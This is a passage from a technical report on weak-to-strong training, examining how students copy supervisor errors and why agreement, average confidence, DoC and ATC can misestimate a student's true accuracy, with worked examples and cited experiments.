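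### If the supervisor's errors were random

One version of this relationship does appear in the literature. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, considers labels that random noise has corrupted. With probability ε, a different class chosen at random replaces the true label. For a classifier with accuracy A on questions with k classes, the share of answers that match the noisy labels is then approximately

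agreement = (1 − ε) × A + ε × (1 − A) / (k − 1)

With two classes, this is the identity above with a copying rate of 1 − A, because the classifier matches a randomly wrong label only on questions it would have got wrong anyway. Any classifier that beats chance therefore copies fewer than half of the label errors, so confidence calibrated to the noisy labels is too low.

Penso's experiments show how much harm this can do. He trained networks on medical images with clean labels, then fitted a temperature on held-out images with 20% of the labels randomly wrong. In eight of nine combinations of dataset and network, calibration was worse than with no temperature scaling. For one network, which classified skin lesions with 91% accuracy, calibration error against the true labels rose from 3.5 points to 18.8. A temperature fitted on clean labels would have reduced it to 2.0. The formula predicts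 an error of about this size. With seven classes, a 91%-accurate network should match only 73% of the noisy labels, so a temperature that fits them should leave its confidence about 18 points too low.

Estimating accuracy A from agreement G with the random-error formula gives impossible values for both students. For two classes and a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time, A = (G − 0.3) / 0.4, so the correcting student's agreement of 0.755 implies an accuracy of 114%, and the copying student's implies 151%. If errors were random, agreement could never exceed the supervisor's accuracy, since even a perfect student would match only the correct labels. Burns and colleagues often measured agreement above that level, so the formula can't describe their students.

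### Whether a calibrated supervisor passes its calibration on

Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated to the truth. If students inherited this calibration, AC would be accurate. A student trained on soft labels must inherit it in one case, when the student's output depends only on the supervisor's output.

Suppose the supervisor is calibrated, so that among questions where it gives yes a probability of w, the true answer is yes for a share w. The student may treat several values of w alike, for example by giving the same probability wherever the supervisor gives 0.75 or 0.85. Cross-entropy pushes the student's probability for this group towards the average of the supervisor's probabilities. If the two values are equally common, that average is 0.8, which is also the share of the group whose true answer is yes, so the student is calibrated to the truth.

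This student cannot be more accurate than its supervisor, because it has no information beyond the supervisor's output, and when a calibrated supervisor gives "yes" a probability above 0.5, "yes" is the best available guess. The guarantee therefore covers only students that are no more accurate than their supervisors.

A student that knows more can lose the calibration entirely. Suppose that half the true answers are yes, and that the supervisor gives yes a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3. Its preferred answer is right 70% of the time, and its errors are random. It is perfectly calibrated. The student can tell from its pretraining which questions have the answer yes, but it learns how confident to be from the soft labels. On questions whose true answer is yes, the labels are 0.7 in 70% of cases and 0.3 in the other 30%, so their average is

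0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The student answers every question correctly and reports a confidence of 0.58. AC is 42 points too low.

The example points to a more general limit, again derived here and not published. A student that fits its soft labels has an AC equal to the average probability the supervisor gives to the student's answers. That can't be higher than the average probability the supervisor gives to its own preferred answers, which is the supervisor's mean confidence. If the supervisor is calibrated to the truth, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the student's AC can't exceed the supervisor's accuracy, however good the student is. Weak-to-strong training usually aims for a student that beats its supervisor, and AC would put the accuracy of every such student at or below its supervisor's.

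The next table compares the two kinds of label for a calibrated two-class supervisor that always has confidence 0.7. With soft labels, AC is 0.7 for each matching answer and 0.3 for each non-matching one, so it averages 0.3 + 0.4 × G.

| Student | Accuracy | AC after hard labels | AC after soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the supervisor | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| Copying student | 0.725 | 0.905 | 0.662 |
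| Correcting student | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.602 |
| Perfect student | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.580 |

In both columns, AC falls as accuracy rises. With hard labels, AC is much too high for the weaker students and too low for the better ones. With soft labels, AC is right for the exact copy and too low for the rest.

### What distilled students inherit in practice

Most experiments on whether a student inherits its teacher's calibration come from distillation, where a large teacher trains a smaller student. This is the reverse of weak-to-strong training, but the student still learns from another model's probabilities. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) concludes that matching those probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

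A poorly calibrated teacher often produces a poorly calibrated student. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher, a language model answering multiple-choice questions, had a mean confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on its output probabilities had a mean confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. A second student learned from the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations. The probe had a mean confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 50.3%, and its student had a mean confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%. Using the probe cut the student's overconfidence from 21 points to 6, but the student was still less well calibrated than the probe, which was overconfident by less than 2 points.

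The training method also matters. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) studied image classifiers distilled with mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Well-calibrated teachers produced well-calibrated students, and the student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was better calibrated than its teacher. One teacher was less accurate than the others but had fairly stable calibration. Its student kept that calibration and was hardly more accurate, as happens when a student has learned little that its teacher has not.

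*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the transfer of calibration from teacher to student is largely untested for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. It predicts that calibration will transfer less well for agents, because small imitation errors accumulate and lead the student into situations the teacher never met. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will also be too optimistic where the teacher would succeed and the student can't. A weakly supervised student may instead succeed where its supervisor fails, and an estimate fitted to the supervisor would then be too pessimistic.

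### A bound on how far calibration can drift

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study inheritance in the weak-to-strong setting itself. Their theorem limits the difference between the student's calibration error and the supervisor's by how much their outputs differ. They measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over questions. Calling the average d, the two-class version is

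|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

When the divergence d is zero, student and supervisor give the same probabilities and have the same calibration error. The limit on the difference between their calibration errors rises quickly with d, reaching 10 percentage points at 0.01 and 22 at 0.05. A student with confidence 0.83 wherever its supervisor has 0.70 has a divergence of about 0.05. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 2 points would require a divergence below about 0.0004, and a student that close to its supervisor would hardly be worth training.

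The theorem also fails as stated, and the perfect student with confidence 0.58 is a counterexample. Its average divergence from its supervisor is about 0.07, so under the theorem their calibration errors should differ by at most 26 points. But the supervisor's error is zero and the student's is 42 points.

The mistake is in a step of the proof that replaces the share of correct answers at each level of confidence with the true probability for each individual question, which is a different quantity. The proof actually bounds the change in the average distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones. In the example, that distance is 42 points for both the supervisor and the student. The supervisor is 30 points from the true probability on 70% of questions and 70 points from it on the rest. These errors are in opposite directions, so they cancel when we compute calibration but not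 when we average distances. The corrected bound therefore holds, but we can learn little from it about whether AC can be trusted.

### More training, lower accuracy and better calibration

Yao and colleagues also ran experiments, whose results don't depend on whether the theorem holds. They trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people had marked as less harmful. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the supervisors on one set of 4,000 pairs with true labels, trained the students on a second set with soft weak labels, and used a third set for testing.

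Students with larger supervisors were more accurate, but their calibration error first fell and then rose as supervisor size increased. Yao and colleagues interpret this fall and rise as a possible trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and the student's disagreement with the supervisor. Larger students also tended to be worse calibrated. The calibration errors are unsigned, so they don't show whether AC would have been too high or too low.

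They then trained students for more epochs, or passes through the data, using the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. Accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisor's levels. The Pythia supervisor was 92.5% accurate with a calibration error of 4.9 points, and the GPT-2 supervisor was 91.0% accurate with a calibration error of 4.2 points. The largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than its supervisor.

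This fits the table of soft-label students above. As a student becomes a copy of a well-calibrated supervisor, its confidence becomes a better guide to its accuracy, but its accuracy falls. An evaluator who took falling calibration error as a sign of progress would train for too long.

### How much students copy

The copying rate matters most when students train on hard labels, and Burns and colleagues have the most direct evidence about it. They found that on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students gave the supervisor's answer less often than smaller ones. This is surprising because the students were trained to imitate the supervisor, and larger models have more capacity to learn its errors. The trend was similar in reward modelling, and on chess puzzles larger students agreed with the supervisor less often overall.

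The identity implies that a lower copying rate reduces G and raises accuracy. If two students differ only in copying rate, an evaluator who compares their agreement will prefer the student with lower agreement.

The evidence suggests that ordinary students copy more than half of their supervisors' errors on the language tasks, though it does not give a single copying rate. Burns and colleagues tried an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions. This loss lowered student-supervisor agreement, mainly because students copied fewer errors. Even so, agreement was at least as high as the student's accuracy in all but a handful of settings, which on yes-or-no questions means a copying rate of at least a half. Ordinary students, trained without this loss, usually copied more errors, so their rates should have been higher still. If so,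 G overstates the accuracy of most ordinary students in these experiments, but AC may not, because these students trained on soft labels.

The copying rate depends on whether the student can predict when its supervisor will be wrong. Suppose the true answer to each of 100 questions is yes, but the supervisor answers no to 30 of them. If the student cannot tell those 30 from the rest, training with cross-entropy leads it to answer yes every time with confidence 0.7. It copies none of the errors and is always right, but its AC is 0.7. If the 30 errors are exactly the questions with a double negative, and the student can recognise these, it learns to answer no to them and yes to the rest, with confidence close to 1. It then copies every error, so it is right 70% of the time with an AC of about 1.

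Burns and colleagues created both cases in an experiment on science questions. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for each question. In one version, the supervisors used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. The students agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct, and were only slightly more accurate than them. In the other version, the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels.

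In Li and Cai's theory of linear students, a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a supervisor's accuracy how much of its error the student will pick up. The theory covers squared error and linear learners, so it does not give a copying rate for a fine-tuned language model.

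How much a student copies its supervisor also changes during training. When the labels came from a real weak model, Burns and colleagues often saw students improve at first and then begin to learn the supervisor's errors. Students learned the errors much faster when the labels were wrong on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

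More weak labels can have the same effect as longer training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses linear regression where the student and teacher can learn the same set of functions and the student trains to convergence on the teacher's labels. With too many examples, the student eventually loses its advantage over the teacher, as expected if unlimited weak labels lead to perfect imitation. A developer who adds weak labels to improve a student could therefore see its agreement with the teacher rise while its accuracy falls.

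Burns and colleagues also tested the case where copying is easy. They included the supervisor's answer in each question, then asked the student for its own. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students did almost no better than their supervisors. If superhuman models copy people more readily than today's students copy small models, high agreement will be even weaker evidence of high accuracy.

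## Choosing the reference labels: weak labels, or true labels from other questions

DoC and ATC need a labelled reference set. Under weak supervision, an evaluator can usually either have the supervisor label any number of questions of the same kind as the target questions, or have people give true labels to other questions, which are usually easier. With weak labels, both estimators estimate the student's agreement with its supervisor. If the reference set is easier questions with true labels, they start from the student's true accuracy on those questions, but their estimate for harder questions can still be far too high.

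### Weak labels on the same kind of question

Suppose the evaluator takes a large pool of questions that the student did not train on, splits it at random into a reference set and a target set, and treats the supervisor's answers to the reference questions as correct. Both estimators then return G, the agreement rate. The proof is an original derivation from the definitions.

1. The student's measured accuracy on the reference set is the share of its answers that match the supervisor's, which is G.
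2. Because the split is random, the student's confidence has the same distribution in both sets, apart from sampling error.
3. DoC is G − (mean reference confidence − mean target confidence). The two means are equal, so DoC is G.
4. ATC chooses a threshold that a share G of the reference answers reach. The same share of the target answers reach it, so ATC is G.

The proof would still hold, and DoC and ATC would still return G, if the student's confidence were a random number unrelated to the question. Step 4 only requires the scores to vary enough for a suitable threshold to exist.

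Garg and colleagues prove the ATC half for true labels as part of the earlier bound on sampling error. The proof depends only on whether the student's answers match the supplied labels, so it also holds for weak labels. An evaluator could easily collect 100,000 weak labels, and the bound would then put ATC within about 1 percentage point of G. This would be a very precise estimate of the student's agreement with the weak labels, rather than of its accuracy.

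AC does not use a reference set, but it also equals G if the evaluator first adjusts confidence using weak labels. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) studies the rule described earlier, which sets mean confidence equal to accuracy on a labelled set. If the labels are weak, this rule makes mean confidence equal to G.

Ordinary temperature scaling, which minimises the negative log-likelihood, gives nearly the same result. Clarté and colleagues compared the two methods on eight combinations of image dataset and network, and the temperatures never differed by more than 0.14. On a yes-or-no task, the reason is easy to derive. For each answer, let m be the log-odds before scaling, c the confidence after scaling, and a either 1 if the answer matches the label or 0 if it doesn't. The loss is lowest when

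Σ m × (c − a) = 0

The method of Clarté and colleagues requires Σ (c − a) = 0. Ordinary temperature scaling differs only in giving more weight to answers the student was more confident about. If some temperature calibrates the student to the weak labels, both methods find it and AC equals G. Otherwise, ordinary scaling can leave AC somewhat above or below G.

The copying and correcting students from the previous section show how misleading this can be.

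| | AC after scaling to weak labels | DoC | ATC | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying student | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.725 |
| Correcting student | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.875 |

Like AC, DoC and ATC rank the two students in the wrong order. The three estimates would match closely for any student, however accurate, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

If the students trained on soft labels and the evaluator doesn't scale their confidence, AC is much lower, as the previous section showed, so the estimates can differ. The soft labels cause this gap, so it doesn't indicate which estimate is closer to the truth.

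Random errors in the reference labels can make an accuracy estimate too low. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied models that answer only when their uncertainty is below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given. When they flipped 10% of the labels at random, one model went from answering 85% of questions to answering 8.5%, because the flipped labels made it seem less accurate than it was. Label errors that the student has copied make the estimate too high instead, because they count as correct answers.

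If the target questions differ from the reference questions, DoC and ATC with weak labels estimate agreement on the target set, which the evaluator can count directly.

### True labels on easier questions

With true labels, the evaluator knows the student's real accuracy on the reference set, but has to work out what it implies for harder questions, on which the student may perform differently. In the chess experiment described earlier, for example, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles, and the benefit often extended to somewhat harder puzzles but not to the hardest. The experiment tested accuracy rather than confidence, so it doesn't show how well a threshold carries over.

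It can also be hard to tell which questions are easy for the student. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of language questions, it tended to rate longer ones as harder, although the extra context could make them easier for small models.

DoC assumes that the student is equally overconfident on both sets. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 language models violated this assumption badly. They asked each model to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables provided the true probabilities. The models were overconfident for the 1-year range, the hardest, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident for the 20-year range,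 where their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

Using the easiest questions as a reference set for the hardest would give a DoC estimate of 92.0 − (80.5 − 34.2) = 45.7%, which is 36 points too high. AC would be only 25 points too high. DoC does worse because the models were underconfident on the easy questions, and it adds this gap to AC's estimate, which was already too high. The problem was smaller in the five reasoning models, where overconfidence rose by an average of about 2 points for every 10 points of extra difficulty, compared with about 7 points in the six other models. The models stated these probabilities in words, so the probabilities a student gives to its answers may behave differently.

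ATC is accurate when its two kinds of mistake, wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it, balance on the target set as they do on the reference set. Let A be the student's accuracy on the target set, α the share of its wrong answers that reach the threshold, and β the share of its right answers that do not. Then

ATC − A = (1 − A) × α − A × β

Suppose the target questions are harder but α and β stay the same. This means that right answers are as confident as before, and so are wrong ones, but there are more wrong ones. If accuracy on the reference set was A₀, the balance there implies that β = α × (1 − A₀) / A₀. Substituting this into the equation gives a second original result:

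ATC − A = α × (A₀ − A) / A₀

For example, suppose accuracy is 90% on the easy questions and 70% on the hard ones, and 45% of wrong answers reach the threshold. ATC's estimate is then 0.45 × 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.10 too high, at 80%, and reflects only half of the fall in accuracy. For ATC to be right, a larger share of the student's right answers must drop below the threshold on the hard questions, or a smaller share of its wrong answers must reach it. The evaluator cannot check this without true labels on the hard questions, which is a case of the limit in Proposition 1.

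Salem and colleagues found a similar weakness in their thresholds. They set a threshold on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard and a sixth were easy. The error rate went over the 10% limit in 47% of trials for one model, 32% for another and 15% for the third. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the first two models never went over, and the third did so in 11% of trials. The researchers had defined difficulty by each model's own uncertainty, which could have exaggerated the problem. But when they used a different model's uncertainty instead, the error rate with a single threshold still went over the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

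Fitting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty could also help an evaluator using ATC, but it requires true labels at every level. If the reference set contains only easy questions, the evaluator can't fit a threshold for the hard ones.

### Copied errors above the threshold

Weak supervision can make a threshold fitted on easy questions even less reliable. The student trains on weak labels for hard questions, and many of those labels are wrong. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, the student can learn to repeat them with high confidence. The supervisor makes few mistakes on easy questions, so the reference set contains few copied errors, and a threshold fitted on it does not account for them.

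In this invented example, the student answers 100 easy reference questions and 100 hard target questions. The supervisor gets 20 of the hard questions wrong because they contain a double negative.

| | Right, above threshold | Right, below | Wrong, above | Wrong, below | ATC | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hard questions, early in training | 62 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
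| Hard questions, late in training | 62 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Early in training, the student is unsure about the 20 double negatives. It gets 6 of them right, and all 20 answers are below the threshold. Across all the questions, 8 wrong answers are above the threshold and 8 right answers are below it, so ATC's estimate is exactly right. By the end of training, the student has learned to copy the supervisor on the double negatives, so all 20 answers are wrong and above the threshold. Accuracy has fallen by 6 points, while ATC's estimate has risen by 20. This error can't be detected from the reference set, because the student's answers to the easy questions have not changed.

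The other estimators are no better here. If every answer above the threshold has confidence 0.95 and every answer below it has 0.65, then late in training AC is 0.92 and DoC is 0.90.

An evaluator might test the threshold with weak labels, by fitting it to the student's agreement with the supervisor on easy questions and checking whether it predicts their agreement on hard ones. But the threshold can pass this test even when the accuracy estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the student in the example matches its supervisor on 90 of the easy questions and, late in training, on 90 of the hard ones. The threshold correctly predicts agreement of 0.90, but the student's accuracy is 0.64. Agreement is higher than accuracy because errors the student copies from the supervisor count as matches.

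### How well thresholds carry over in language models

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ATC for language models. It tests nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and another language model checked each answer against the reference solution. The checker's verdicts matched human judgement on 99% of a sample of 1,000.

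They used all 385 groups of one to four benchmarks as reference sets, and estimated each model's accuracy on the benchmarks left out. This tests ATC on new kinds of question when the reference set has true labels.

A written answer has no single confidence, so ATC needs another score. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. From these probabilities, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro computed two quantities at each step:

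- Surprise is −log(probability of the token that the model wrote). It is low when the model expected that token.
- Entropy is the measure of spread defined earlier, here computed over the 20 most likely next tokens.

They then reduced each list of values to one number, for example by taking the sum, average or maximum, and ran ATC with 17 scores. The table gives the median error in percentage points for some of them. It also includes a small classifier that they trained on ten entropy statistics to predict whether an answer is right. Averaging the classifier's predictions gives an accuracy estimate.

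| Score | All reference sets | Easiest and hardest (GSM8K and OlympiadBench) | Middling (MATH and SciBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, maximum entropy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| ATC, total surprise | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| ATC, total entropy | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| ATC, maximum surprise | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| ATC, average entropy | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| ATC, average surprise | 17 | 15 | 22 |
| ATC, geometric mean of token probabilities | 20 | 24 | 16 |
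| Trained classifier | 13 | 9 | 14 |

The median error for the 17 scores ranged from 8 to 20 points over all reference sets, and from 7 to 24 on the two pairs in the table. The worst figures, for the geometric mean, are suspicious because it should have the same error as average surprise. Both scores rank answers in the same order, although high values mean confidence for the geometric mean and uncertainty for average surprise, and ATC depends only on this order. The difference must come from how the researchers ran the calculation, perhaps from ranking the answers the wrong way round. Without the geometric mean, the errors on the two pairs range from 7 to 22 points.

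Even the best score had a median error of 8 points. This may be accurate enough to find the benchmarks on which a model does badly, but not to tell whether its accuracy is 85% or 90%.

The trained classifiers' error depended heavily on the choice of reference benchmarks. Their median error was between 20 and 27 points with one benchmark, depending on the language model, and between 6 and 16 with four. A mix of difficulties could make up for having fewer benchmarks. With just two, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and OlympiadBench, the median error was 8.7 points, about the same as with the best group of four. With GPQA and LiveMathBench, which are both hard, it was 25.9 points.

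Errors were lowest when the language models got between about 40% and 65% of the reference questions right. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro explain that a classifier needs examples of both successes and failures. The formula derived above suggests another reason to expect this pattern with ATC. ATC's error grows with the difference between reference and target accuracy, and a middling reference accuracy is never very far from the target accuracy.

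However, the best ATC scores did not benefit from combining the easiest and hardest benchmarks. Total surprise did better with the middling pair, and maximum entropy did about equally well with either pair. The combination helped the classifier and some of the weaker scores, such as average surprise. ATC fits only one number, so varied examples may help it less.

### Choosing a score for written answers

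AC and DoC need a score that estimates the probability that an answer is right, and most scores for written answers don't. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording, which is tiny for a long answer even if the model gives its conclusion a high probability. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.00004. ATC can use any score that ranks the answers, so it is the most practical of the three estimators for written answers.

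Michael and colleagues warn that the probability of the final answer alone, such as the letter C on a multiple-choice question, is misleading after written reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it gives C a high probability because it is repeating itself.

The next choice is whether to total the surprise (negative log probability) of an answer's tokens or average it. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.90, and another has 200, each with probability 0.95. The short answer ranks as more confident by total surprise (2.1 versus 10.3), but the long one does by average surprise (0.051 versus 0.105). If a model writes longer answers to harder questions, the total will reflect this, but the average may not.

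Totals did better on the science and mathematics benchmarks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on the MATH benchmark, for example, this was 91% with total entropy but 41% with average surprise, which is worse than guessing.

The pattern reversed on open-ended chat, where the researchers compared scores with another language model's ratings of responses in 11 categories. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, average entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with these ratings, and total entropy only 0.14. Length probably means something different in chat, where a long response may just be what the user asked for.

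*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) also gives some support for average surprise. On familiar questions, average surprise predicted whether answers were right about as well as trained estimators did, and it predicted this much better than they did when the questions changed. The trained estimators had learned which kinds of question were easy, which did not carry over to the new questions. The study compared averages only with trained estimators, so it doesn't contradict the results on totals.

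A score that ranks answers well may still need a different threshold on each dataset. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on trivia questions was from that target. For Llama-3-8B with average surprise, the difference was 3 points when the threshold came from the same trivia dataset, 9 when it came from another set of factual questions, and 10 when it came from school mathematics. Only four of the 19 scores they tested kept the difference below 10 points with every reference set and both models. One of these was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to the same question vary.

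Converting a score into a probability does not avoid the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a conversion from token probabilities to the chance that a model would agree with itself if asked again. When the researchers fitted the conversion on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the resulting probabilities were less well calibrated than the raw token probabilities.

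An evaluator with several labelled datasets can compare scores directly by fitting each score's threshold on some of the datasets and estimating accuracy on the others. This is better than choosing the score that best separates right from wrong answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relationship between how well their trained classifier separated individual answers and how accurately it estimated a benchmark's overall accuracy. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in the average.

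The prompt and sampling settings should be the same for the reference and target questions. When Salem and colleagues took a threshold fitted on a standard prompt and used it with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate among answered questions rose from 7% to 20%. Fitting a new threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Wording the prompt more formally made hardly any difference.

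### What remains untested for weakly supervised students

None of the language models in these experiments had trained on a weaker model's labels. When such a model gets a mathematics problem wrong, its confidence is often low at some point in its reasoning, which entropy can detect. A student that has learned to copy a mistake may repeat it with high confidence. The errors of 7 to 24 points therefore may not apply to weakly supervised students, and there is reason to expect larger errors where copying is common.

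The benefit of mixing easy and hard reference questions may also be hard to get. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's experiments, the benefit depended on true labels for olympiad problems, but people use weak supervision because they lack true labels for the hardest questions.

Researchers could test this with the 2023 design, where true labels exist but the student never sees them. They could train students on weak labels for questions of every difficulty, fit ATC on true labels for the easy ones, and compare its estimates with true accuracy on the hard ones. They could also record which wrong answers match the supervisor's, to see whether copied errors are the ones that reach ATC's threshold.

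### A rule for choosing the reference set

The reference set should have true labels and consist of questions that the student did not train on, including the hardest ones that people can label reliably. The prompt and answer format should be the same as for the target questions. If the target questions are harder than anything in the reference set, the estimate is probably too high. If only weak labels are available, the agreement rate should be reported, but not called accuracy. If experts can label even a small random sample of the target questions, it is better to start with those.

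## Allowing for a confidence loss or other sharpening

A student's confidence also depends on its training loss, because some losses reward confident answers whether or not they are right. Sharpening is any change that raises confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. Enough of it pushes AC close to 1 for any student. Sharpening affects DoC less, and it changes ATC only if it changes how the answers rank by confidence.

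### Sharpening every answer by the same rule

On a yes-or-no task, the simplest kind of sharpening raises the odds of every answer to the same power. For example, cubing the odds turns 4 to 1 (a confidence of 0.80) into 64 to 1 (a confidence of 0.985). Dividing the logits by a temperature of one third has the same effect. The student's answers don't change, so its accuracy stays the same.

In the earlier ten-question example, the student got 8 of its 10 reference questions right. The table shows its estimates after increasing amounts of sharpening.

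| Odds raised to the power of | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.760 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.786 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

As the power grows, every confidence above 0.5 approaches 1, and so does AC. Mean confidence is then close to 1 on both the reference and target sets, so DoC subtracts almost nothing from the reference accuracy of 0.80, however hard the target set is.

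ATC stays at 0.70 because cubing the odds keeps the answers in the same order. The threshold moves from 0.65 to 0.865, and the same answers are above it. But the evaluator has to refit the threshold after sharpening, because nine of the ten sharpened target answers would be above the old one and ATC would be 0.90.

The same error occurs if sharpening affects the target questions but not the reference questions, perhaps because the student trained only on questions like the target ones. ATC is again 0.90, and DoC is 0.80 − (0.823 − 0.892) = 0.869, which is higher than the student's accuracy on the reference set.

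Extreme sharpening can also create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that developers often use to save memory, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. If we raise the odds in the example to the twentieth power, the confidences of nine reference answers and nine target answers round to 1. No threshold then has exactly eight reference answers above it, and the closest choice gives an ATC estimate of 0.90. Ranking the answers by the difference between their two logits avoids these ties, as long as the evaluator takes the logits before converting them to probabilities.

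With more than two classes, sharpening can also change how answers rank by confidence. For example, an answer with class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. If we cube the probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, the first answer's confidence becomes 0.52 and the second's becomes 0.69, because the second answer's largest probability was further ahead of its next largest. An evaluator can avoid this too by using the difference between the two largest logits as the score for ATC, since a temperature multiplies every such difference by the same number.

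### The auxiliary confidence loss

The main source of sharpening in weak-to-strong training is the auxiliary confidence loss. Burns and colleagues introduced it to help the student learn the intended task without copying its supervisor's mistakes, so it rewards confidence even in predictions that contradict the weak labels.

Let w be the probability that the weak label gives to yes, and q the probability that the student gives to yes. Let h be the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The loss on each question is

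loss = (1 − α) × CE(w, q) + α × CE(h, q)

Here CE(target, q) is the earlier cross-entropy formula, applied to a target and the student's probability of yes.

The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. Burns and colleagues used 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They started α at 0 and raised it steadily to its full value over the first 20% of training, so the student had some time to learn the task before the loss began to reinforce its answers.

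To harden the predictions, they chose a new cut-off for q in each batch of 32 questions so that exactly half the predictions became yes, rather than always using 0.5. This builds in the knowledge that their datasets had about as many yes answers as no answers. It usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings.

Because of the half-and-half rule, the loss sometimes trains the student against its own answer. If a perfect student gets a batch with 18 yeses and 14 noes, the loss treats its two least confident yeses as noes. In random batches of 32 from a balanced dataset, this affects about two questions per batch on average. If 80% of the true answers were yes, it would affect about 10. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues advise working out the share of yeses from the weak model's predictions.

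Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms combine into one:

loss = CE((1 − α) × w + α × h, q)

The student therefore learns from a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer. Suppose the weak label gives yes a probability of 0.3 but the student's current answer is yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825, so the student becomes more confident in an answer that is probably wrong according to the weak label.

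The confidence loss could improve accuracy a lot. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 90%, that would take the student from 67.5% to about 84%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm.

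EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, tried the confidence loss with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student did better with it on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The group points out that the 2023 results also showed little effect at about this size.

### Other ways to reward confidence

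Burns and colleagues also tried simpler loss terms that push q away from 0.5, including a penalty on the student's entropy. These helped in early experiments with linear classifiers, but usually did worse than the main loss when the researchers fine-tuned whole models. The sign of the entropy penalty is worth checking before implementing it, because the paper prints the penalty as p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5, so minimising it would make the student less confident.

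EleutherAI's entropy version replaces h with q in the main loss, so the second term becomes α times the student's entropy. EleutherAI also tested a loss that skips any question on which the student's confidence has passed a cut-off, so the weak label can no longer correct that confidence. Neither loss was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

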